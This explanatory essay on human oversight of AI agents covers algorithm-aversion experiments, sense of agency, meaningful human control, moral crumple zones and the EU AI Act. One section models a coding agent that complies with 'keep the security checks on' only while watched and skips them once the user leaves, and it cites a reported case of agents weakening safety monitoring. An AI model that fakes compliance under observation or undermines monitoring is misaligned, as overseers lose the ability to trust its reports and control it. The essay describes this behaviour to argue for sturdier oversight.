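The first reply is the least convincing. Mitchell and colleagues support it with users' own reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI, but neither shows that people get worse at supervising agents after months of doing it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session, so it could be temporary boredom. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more than new ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply losing skill, although nobody checked whether they interrupted at the right moments. The expertise study doesn't resolve the question because it rates people session by session and doesn't track how the same person's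 knowledge changes.

A direct test would give the same supervisors planted errors when they start and again after several months. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors as a remedy. An employer would occasionally slip a known mistake into an agent's output, and a reviewer who missed it would get a break, a different task or more training. Their other remedies include having people regularly work without AI, having them record their own answer before seeing the agent's, and barring them from reviewing work they would benefit from approving.

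Planted errors might also help simply by making mistakes less rare. Wauters's players did far better when they expected to find some. But planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might also learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

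## Feeling in control and having an effect

A person who steers an agent sees what it does next, but not what it would have done without their input. If a traveler types "a quiet hotel, please" and the agent books one, the traveler will probably feel responsible for the choice, even though the agent might have booked the same hotel anyway.

### The same request, sent and unsent

Effective influence is how far a person's input moves an agent's actions towards what the person wants, compared with giving no input. The value of an intervention comes from the same comparison, minus whatever is lost by interrupting. If all that matters is whether the agent takes the wanted action, effective influence is how much the input changes the probability of that action.

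Suppose two booking agents have the same request box and both reply "Got it, somewhere quiet". Without a request, each picks a quiet hotel 20% of the time. Asking for one raises this to 25% with agent A and 80% with agent B. Typing the request feels the same with both, but it has twelve times as much influence on B, an increase of 60 percentage points rather than 5. A third agent, C, already prefers quiet hotels and ignores the box.

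| Agent | Quiet hotel without the request | With the request | Influence | Quiet hotels it would have booked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 80% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |

(The last column assumes that the request never costs the traveler a quiet hotel.)

After a dozen trips, the traveler will notice that A often disappoints them. But if they always send the request, they can't tell B from C. A developer can tell them apart by running the agent from the same starting point with and without the request. About ten runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect B's response, while an 80% chance of detecting A's would take roughly 1,100 of each.

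Comparing the effects of a request and its opposite tests whether the content matters. A comparison with silence may not show this, because any message might help some agents by making them look again. Park and colleagues tested robots with both correct and inverted corrections, and the robots succeeded about as often after either.

Counting how often people use the controls is easier but less informative. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, adopts a definition of "objective control" as how much users influence the generated text, and uses their interactions with the assistant as indicators of it. By that measure, a traveler who has to ask agent A five times could seem to have more control than one who asks agent B once.

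People who oversee real systems face the same uncertainty. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied tutors who supervised an AI system over three months. After the researchers changed the interface, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other's rating stayed the same. But the tutors still didn't know whether or how their feedback mattered.

### A forecast people could change

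The best-known evidence that people value a little control comes from forecasting. Many people stop using a statistical model once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if they would make bigger ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept such a model if they could change its forecasts within a limit. Changing a forecast is simpler than steering an agent, because any change within the limit is final.

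In Study 1, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardized math test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups chose before starting whether to use the model's forecasts or their own.

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
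|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% |
| Use them freely | No choice to make: everyone saw them |

All three groups that could change the model's forecasts were more accurate and earned more than the first group. They did better because they relied more on the model, not because they were better forecasters. People who could change the forecasts freely moved them by 8.2 percentiles on average, while those who chose the model with the 10-percentile limit moved them by 4.7.

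Study 2, run online with 816 people, varied how much they could change a model's output. Only 47% chose the model when they couldn't change it. When they could change its output by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and these shares didn't differ significantly.

Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles at best. People who chose the model under this limit moved its forecasts by just 1.3 percentiles on average. Cutting the limit by 80% hardly changed people's willingness to use the model, although Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of one percentile might have deterred more people.

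#### After seeing the mistakes

Study 3 looked at what happens once people have used the model and seen its errors. In a first round of ten forecasts, half of the 818 participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who couldn't, and the 10-percentile limit made little difference to their satisfaction.

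Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Among those who could make adjustments the first time, with or without the limit, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it that way. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. But people in the unchanged-model group hadn't made any forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen how badly they would do.

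| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall.

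The effect also appears when the forecasts come from a person. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

### Later experiments

Two later experiments found similar effects in other tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 students forecast share prices and could choose to use an algorithm. When they could not adjust its forecasts, 44% chose it, compared with 69% when they could adjust them by up to €5. A third group could instead set how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, and 58% of them used it. With about 50 people per group, chance could explain the difference between 44% and 58%.

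In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 participants predict hourly bike rentals. Letting participants adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose to use the model from 51% to 74%. Charts showing how the model worked made no significant difference, as 64% chose the model after seeing the charts and 60% chose it without them. People apparently cared more about being able to change the answer than about understanding it, although the study didn't check whether anyone had studied the charts.

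The effect has been harder to reproduce elsewhere. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, repeated the experiment on two crowdwork platforms and found that involving users didn't always make them rely more on the model. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model reduced their aversion, but letting them change its inputs didn't. Cheng's later paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which has the same main title as the original, describes the results as only partly confirming the earlier findings.

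### Good advice or empty consent

These results have a reassuring interpretation. People often reject advice that is better than their own judgment, but they accept it when they have a small say in the result. Their changes may make some forecasts worse, but a tight limit on those changes keeps the damage small, and they still forecast much better than they would alone.

They also suggest how a company could win acceptance without giving people any real oversight. Suppose the model ranks a student at the 40th percentile, but the forecaster knows that she has won a national math prize and belongs near the 95th. If the forecaster can adjust the forecast by at most 10 percentiles, he can raise it only to the 50th, which is still about 45 percentiles too low.

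Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, provide the strongest evidence for this second interpretation. They gave 292 people the same test-score task and had them choose between equally accurate recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. When people had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could change it freely, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often.

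It also raised people's confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, while the average error grew from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People wanted accurate predictions, but their changes made the predictions less accurate, so their effective influence was slightly negative.

People were also worse at correcting large errors. When a recommendation was off by at least 26 percentiles, they changed it 60% of the time, compared with 64% for smaller errors, and they made smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake".

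That may be too harsh, because participants changed 63% of all recommendations and so weren't simply approving everything. But they saw only the facts the model had used, and nobody told them how accurate earlier predictions had been. If a student did far better than those facts suggested, nothing on the screen would have revealed it. The experiment shows that being able to change a model's recommendations is of little use to people who have no information beyond what the model used.

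A wrong recommendation can also influence the person who is meant to catch it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments.

The reassuring interpretation fits the forecasting experiments better, because the model had the same information as the people and was usually more accurate. It fits a booking agent less well, because an interface that lets travelers change only small details wastes information that only they have. Customer satisfaction might not reveal the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude that people rated favorably even though their beliefs, values or actions had become less aligned with reality.

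### What makes people feel in control

Being satisfied with a system or willing to use it is different from feeling in control of it. In a survey of chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found an average satisfaction of 4.22 but an average perceived control of only 3.33. The two were modestly correlated (0.32). The forecasting experiments therefore don't show how much control people felt they had.

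Psychologists call the feeling of causing events through one's own actions the sense of agency. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had people steer a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The computer obeyed every key press in one condition and ignored the wrong ones in another. People performed better and felt more in control with this help, even though the computer ignored many of their commands.

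The help worked because the computer had the dot's intended destination. Someone who wanted to steer the dot into a corner instead would soon have found out how little control they had. An agent that silently discards "mistaken" requests could likewise make people feel in control until they want something unexpected.

Success can make people feel in control even when it depends on luck. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that changed color unpredictably, and the target's color when the dot arrived determined whether they succeeded. They reported more control after successes, although steering the dot had been almost the same in both cases. A traveler using agent C, which ignores the request box but usually picks quiet hotels, might well feel in control for the same reason.

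Too much help can weaken people's sense of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Each click on the target produced a tone after a delay, and people estimated how long the delay was. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they feel they caused the sound, so their estimates indirectly measure their sense of agency. The delay still seemed shorter with mild help, but this effect weakened significantly with medium or strong help.

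This result and the robot-arm study in which people finished faster but felt less in control both seem to conflict with Wen's result. Predictability may explain the difference. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, people's sense of agency over a robot probably depends on whether it acts as they predict and performs as well as they expect. Wen's computer withheld turns but never made one of its own, while the robot arm sometimes moved in directions that surprised people.

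#### Three suggestions instead of one

Having several options can also make people feel more in control. In *Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023), 129 people wrote short texts with GPT-3, a language model that is now outdated. The software offered one or three suggestions at a time, and in some versions people could also type an instruction such as "suggest a cocktail".

Writers felt less in control when they were shown one suggestion than when they were shown three (odds ratio for a higher control rating = 0.67). Being able to type instructions made writers feel more able to influence the suggestions, but the increase in felt control wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.058). They typed an instruction with only about one in five requests. In their comments, 75 writers preferred several suggestions and 23 preferred one.

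A longer list can give people real influence. If each suggestion independently has a 20% chance of being what the writer wants, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the three are near copies, the chance stays close to 20%. But writers who saw one suggestion at a time could press a key for another as often as they liked, so two presses would also give them a 49% chance. The list may have made writers feel more in control mainly by showing the alternatives side by side.

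### Who set the goals

All these measures take the person's goal as given, but in longer work the AI system may also shape that goal. Someone who asks for a day in Manhattan may end up with a plan that includes a rest stop after lunch, and later forget whether they or the system suggested it.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a method called CoTrace to reconstruct this from conversation logs. It divides each goal into a desired outcome, such as the day plan, and requirements, which are the smallest conditions that someone can check with a yes or no. Language models then do most of the analysis:

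1. They split each message into small actions and label each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
2. They list the requirements and record which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. They judge whether earlier actions led to each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and score the strength of the connection from 1 to 5.
4. The software adds up each side's scores.

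Suppose the assistant asks whether any children are coming, and the user replies, "Yes, so add a rest stop after lunch." The user scores 5 for creating the requirement. If the assistant scores 2 for indirectly influencing it with the question, the user's share is 5/7, or 71%, even though the user might never have thought of the stop without the question.

In 638 real chatbot conversations, people did 75 to 89% of the goal shaping, and the models contributed more as goals became more specific. Similarly, Claude Code users made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions.

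Autonomous agents seemed to contribute less than chatbots. They created 5% of the requirements in writing tasks and 18% in planning tasks, while chatbots created 33% and 38%. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states, so it misses an agent's preference for location when the agent silently picks a hotel near the station. In simulations, making agents send a message before each tool call raised their share of requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. Some of that increase may come from agents stating decisions they would otherwise have made silently.

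#### Vague requests and open questions

Kim and colleagues also tested how the user's way of steering affects who sets the requirements. Language models played both the user and the assistant. The assistant normally created 30.65% of the requirements. Its share rose to 69.64% when the simulated user could give vague directions, and to 51.47% when the user could steer with open questions such as "could you look into those topics?"

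A person can therefore steer actively and still leave most of the details to the agent. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. For vague directions, the paper reports increases of 32 percentage points in chat and 18 in the agent setting, but its overall increase of 39 is higher than both, so the averages were probably calculated in different ways. Real users may also be vague in different ways from a language model that has been told it can be vague.

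The number of requirements created had almost no correlation with the quality of the work. The finished work met 62.7% of the user's requirements and 75.1% of the assistant's. The assistant's figure was higher mainly because it often carried out its own ideas as soon as it stated them.

#### Judging one's own share

Ten frequent AI users planned a trip with a language model and rated their own and the model's contributions from 1 to 5. They rated the contributions again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation.

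| Contribution | Average change in rating | Average size of change, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| Own share of carrying out the work | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Model's share of carrying out the work | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own share of shaping the goals | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Model's share of shaping the goals | −0.4 | 1.6 |

Participants apparently overestimated how much of the work they carried out themselves, and none raised that rating afterwards. Their ratings for goals also changed a lot, but in both directions, so there is little sign that people generally claim too much credit for the ideas. Nine of the ten said the analysis helped them notice something new about the collaboration. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

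The second ratings aren't necessarily more accurate than the first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores they saw, which were language models' estimates. In a manual check, the method was more than 90% accurate at identifying goals, requirements and influences, but that doesn't show how much credit a question about children should get for a rest stop.

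## When partial influence amounts to meaningful control

When an agent injures someone or destroys their records, somebody usually has to answer for it. It would be unfair to blame a person who could only make suggestions that the agent ignored. Meaningful human control means enough control that the system responds to human reasons and a person can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aimed to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on, may influence a part of the process that hardly matters, or may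 misjudge what the machine can do.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, which they adapt from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The process may fail to respond to reasons when, for example, an agoraphobic man sees a good reason to go out and help someone in the street but his phobia keeps him indoors.

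The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. If those reasons changed, its behavior would change too, much as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. Good results alone don't show this. One image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The booking agent that picks quiet hotels whatever the traveler types has the same fault. The system must also track the relevant facts, since a car with a rule to protect children still fails if it can't recognize a school bus.

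The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, although everyone may mean well.

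The definition doesn't require anyone to approve each action, and the relevant reasons needn't be the user's. A driverless car, for example, should follow traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. Meaningful control can also serve a bad purpose. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon and deserves the blame. Similarly, a booking agent that pushes expensive hotels to earn a commission may be under meaningful human control, exercised by its maker rather than its user.

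To apply the tracking condition, people first have to agree on which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that two people could agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve a further ambiguity so that designers can apply the idea.

### Four properties for designers

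*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. One of its examples is software that scores job applicants from video interviews.

| Property | What it could mean for the hiring software |
|---|---|
| Explicit moral limits on where the system operates | The employer decides what the software should judge, as well as what it can judge |
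| Compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Applicants, employer and software mean the same thing by "teamwork" |
| Ability and authority that match responsibility | A manager with the final say has the time and information to assess the applicants |
| Links between the system's actions and human decisions | Records show who set the passing score, and that person knew it was their responsibility |

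Matching responsibility to ability and authority matters most for soft steering. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A manager who merely signs off on the software's list has authority without ability. An assistant who is able to see that the list is unfair but has no authority to change it isn't responsible for the result.

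They consider shared control promising, especially where a situation changes quickly and people have to adapt. But it doesn't guarantee the right balance. The person sharing control of the robot arm, for example, pushed the joystick towards the cup, but the arm moved to the canteen instead.

### A case for soft steering in five premises

Because soft steering lets the agent decline, it isn't obvious that it could ever be enough. The following argument is a reconstruction from the research on hints, menus and approval prompts, and none of the researchers presents it in this form. A person has meaningful control over an agent that they steer softly if:

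1. they learn of a problem in time
2. the channel they use can express the correction
3. the agent takes up the correction
4. the harm is still avoidable at that point
5. they can also stop the agent without its cooperation

If all this is true, the person's reasons can change the outcome, as tracking requires. Tracing also requires the person to understand the agent and know that they are responsible for what it does.

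To have meaningful control, a person has to learn of problems, and people often don't notice them. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one tester in seven blocked a dangerous command. The agent can ask questions and a second AI model can raise alerts, so that nobody has to watch every step, but this works only if the alert leaves time to understand the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a car that warns its driver at the last second. Alerts also give some control to whoever designs them, since the person never hears about problems that the alerts miss.

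A person choosing a correction from a menu may not find the one they need. A text box mostly solves this, but it makes it harder for the agent to take up the correction.

Even the best agent in the 2025 web tests succeeded after only about half of the hints. Newer agents probably do better, but any agent that is free to decline advice will sometimes decline good advice, and if it could never decline, the advice would be an override. An agent can still track people's reasons without obeying every instruction. A self-driving car that ignores "go faster" to stay within the speed limit is responding to the lawmakers' reasons. The agent does need to decline for the right reasons, which a developer can test by changing one reason and running the agent again. For example, if it books the train for a traveler who gets carsick on coaches, it should at least consider the coach for one who doesn't.

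An agent can do serious damage in one step, before anyone's message reaches it. Designers can often reduce this risk by changing the agent's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that can't safely deal with cyclists. For a software agent, the equivalent might be a one-hour delay on payments or a trash folder for deleted mail. A password leak can't be undone, so an action that could expose a password needs a check beforehand.

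Even a person who can always stop the agent has to notice the problem in time. Suppose each of the first four premises holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. A hint then prevents the harm in about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the person also has a reliable stop and time to use it when a hint fails, only noticing and timing matter, and the figure rises to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If people notice only 14% of problems, it falls to about 13% (0.14 × 0.9), even with the stop.

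A stop makes up for an agent that offers bad options or responds poorly to hints, but only if people notice the problem. Hints are still needed to get a good booking, since a stop can only prevent a bad one. Stopping can also cause harm, for instance if a car halts on a railway crossing. The argument supports combining soft steering with a stop, not using soft steering alone.

### Three cases

The table applies the premises to three situations.

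| Premise | Remote assistant answering one question | User watching ten agents | Agent whose aims differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person learns in time | Only if the car asks | For some of the agents | Only if the agent can't hide the problem |
| The channel can express the correction | Only as yes or no | Yes | Yes |
| The agent takes it up | Probably, even if the answer is wrong | Often | When it suits the agent's aims |
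| The harm is still avoidable | Yes, if the car waits | Often not, by the time the user looks | Depends on what the agent can reach |
| An independent stop remains | Of little use between questions | Yes, for problems the user notices | Only if the agent can't disable it |

#### One answer to a driverless car

In the Austin school-bus case, the remote assistant influenced the Waymo car, which acted on the assistant's wrong answer. But the assistant became involved only when the car sent a question, and could answer only yes or no. An assistant in that position influences one decision but doesn't control the drive.

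Waymo's engineers arguably have more control than the remote assistants, since they decide when a car requests help and how far it relies on the answer. Even so, a responsibility gap could open between the two groups, like the one between programmers and commanders. The engineers might count on assistants to recognize a school bus, while the assistants count on the car to reject dangerous advice, as the companies told Senator Markey's office their vehicles would. Investigators haven't established whether that happened in Austin. If responsibility depends on ability and authority, the assistant should be responsible for looking carefully at the video, and Waymo for a car that drives on after a single "no".

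#### Ten agents at once

Suppose a developer runs ten coding agents. Each reaches a step worth checking every five minutes, and a proper check takes one minute. That makes 120 minutes of checking per hour, so the developer can check at most half of the steps. If the agents wait for approval, they do only about half as much work; otherwise, at least half of the steps go unchecked.

An automated reviewer that sent one step in ten to the developer would reduce the developer's checking to 12 minutes an hour. The developer would decide 12 steps, and the reviewer would decide the other 108. Meaningful control over those 108 would require somebody to know how often the reviewer misses a problem and to accept responsibility for relying on the reviewer.

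The developer may still be responsible for mistakes they had no time to catch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who can't control the car properly but earlier chose to drink. A developer who knowingly starts more agents than they can supervise has made a similar choice. Users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. A product that starts ten agents with one click and never shows how many steps went unreviewed makes that check difficult.

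#### An agent with different aims

The models in which agents treat advice as evidence assume that the agent and the adviser want the same outcome. If they don't, the agent can understand the advice perfectly and use it for a different purpose.

Suppose training has made a coding agent overvalue finishing quickly. The user writes, "Keep the security checks on." The agent values skipping the checks at 10 if nobody notices and −30 if somebody notices and shuts it down, and it values keeping them on at 0. Skipping them therefore has the higher expected value whenever the chance of being noticed is below 25%.

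The agent initially puts that chance at 10%, which gives skipping the checks an expected value of 6. It takes the message as a sign that the user is paying attention and raises its estimate to 50%. The expected value falls to −10, so the agent keeps the checks on. To the user, the agent appears to have accepted the message. When the user goes home, the agent lowers its estimate back to 10% and skips the checks.

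The message worked only because it showed that someone who could shut the agent down was watching. Soft steering is therefore not a safeguard against such an agent, which can discount advice whenever its aims favor that. It may still work for requests that don't conflict with those aims, such as changing the color of a button. To be protected, the user needs a way to stop the agent that it can't disable, and a source of information other than the agent's own reports.

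The aims don't have to differ much, and malice isn't necessary. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Developers can try to train agents to accept correction whatever the agents' other goals are. That would help if it worked, but an agent's replies to hints can't show that it worked, because an agent that complies only while someone is watching would give the same replies.

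### Who takes the blame

After an accident, the person who last touched the controls is easy to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that had started automatically, and early headlines blamed human error. But a valve had jammed, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

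The rules for certifying a machine can have the same effect. Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Approval prompts could create moral crumple zones too. Under the fourth property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, any outcome should be traceable to a human decision, and whoever made that decision should have known their responsibility at the time. A log of hurried clicks on "approve" meets only the first requirement. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests a fairer use of records, in which people can prove that they met reasonable control obligations at the critical stage. To support such proof, a log would need to include what the prompt showed and how many other prompts the user had answered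 that hour.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident, so this argument need not excuse careless operators. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and its safety driver may have been looking at her phone. But the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Blaming the driver alone leaves out the people who made those design decisions.

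Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. If this contrast holds more widely, people with a little visible control, which soft steering often gives them, are more exposed to blame than people with none.

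#### When oversight rules protect the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably correct algorithms. Rules that assume otherwise make flawed systems look safe to adopt, and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

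Much of Green's evidence is about people correcting predictions, such as risk scores for defendants. His argument is weaker when people are stating their own preferences, but it applies fully when they are supposed to catch dangerous commands.

Removing human oversight would also leave a flawed system with one fewer check, and Green doesn't recommend it. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in a written report, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the report for public review. Under a similar rule for agents, a company couldn't cite user approval as a safeguard until it had measured how often users catch planted errors. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic has already run such a test.

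Green adds that even perfect oversight wouldn't justify an unjust use of an algorithm. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, in which a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary booking or coding agent probably isn't high-risk unless someone uses it in one of the fields the law lists. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

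- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

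The list doesn't mention hints or menus, so the table below is an interpretation that no court has tested.

| Form of steering | What it could help to satisfy | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion or hint | Intervening in the operation | An override, since the agent may decline |
| Correction to a robot's motion | Intervening, and overriding if the robot always yields | A stop that leaves the robot in a safe state |
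| Menu with "none of these" | Disregarding the proposed options | A way to object between questions |
| Approval prompt | Blocking one action | A way to reverse earlier actions |
| Editable plan | Understanding and changing what the system will do | Control over steps the plan leaves out |

A box for hints almost certainly wouldn't meet the requirements. A system that combined hints with approval prompts, a way to reverse actions and an independent stop could meet them, provided people could oversee it effectively. Anthropic's test of approval prompts showed that effective oversight is hard.

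The duty concerning automation bias looks easier to meet. It requires providers to enable people to stay aware of the bias, and an on-screen warning might be enough for that. But Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, so a warning alone probably won't make oversight effective.

A stop has to leave the system in a safe state as well as end the program. OpenClaw's stop phrases work without the model's cooperation, which is a good start, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a payroll database could leave two incomplete copies.

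These requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law that set new start dates. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists them as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The law also moves machinery, including many industrial robots, to separate rules. The European Commission must add matching requirements to those rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

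Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep using hiring software released in early 2027 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design didn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.
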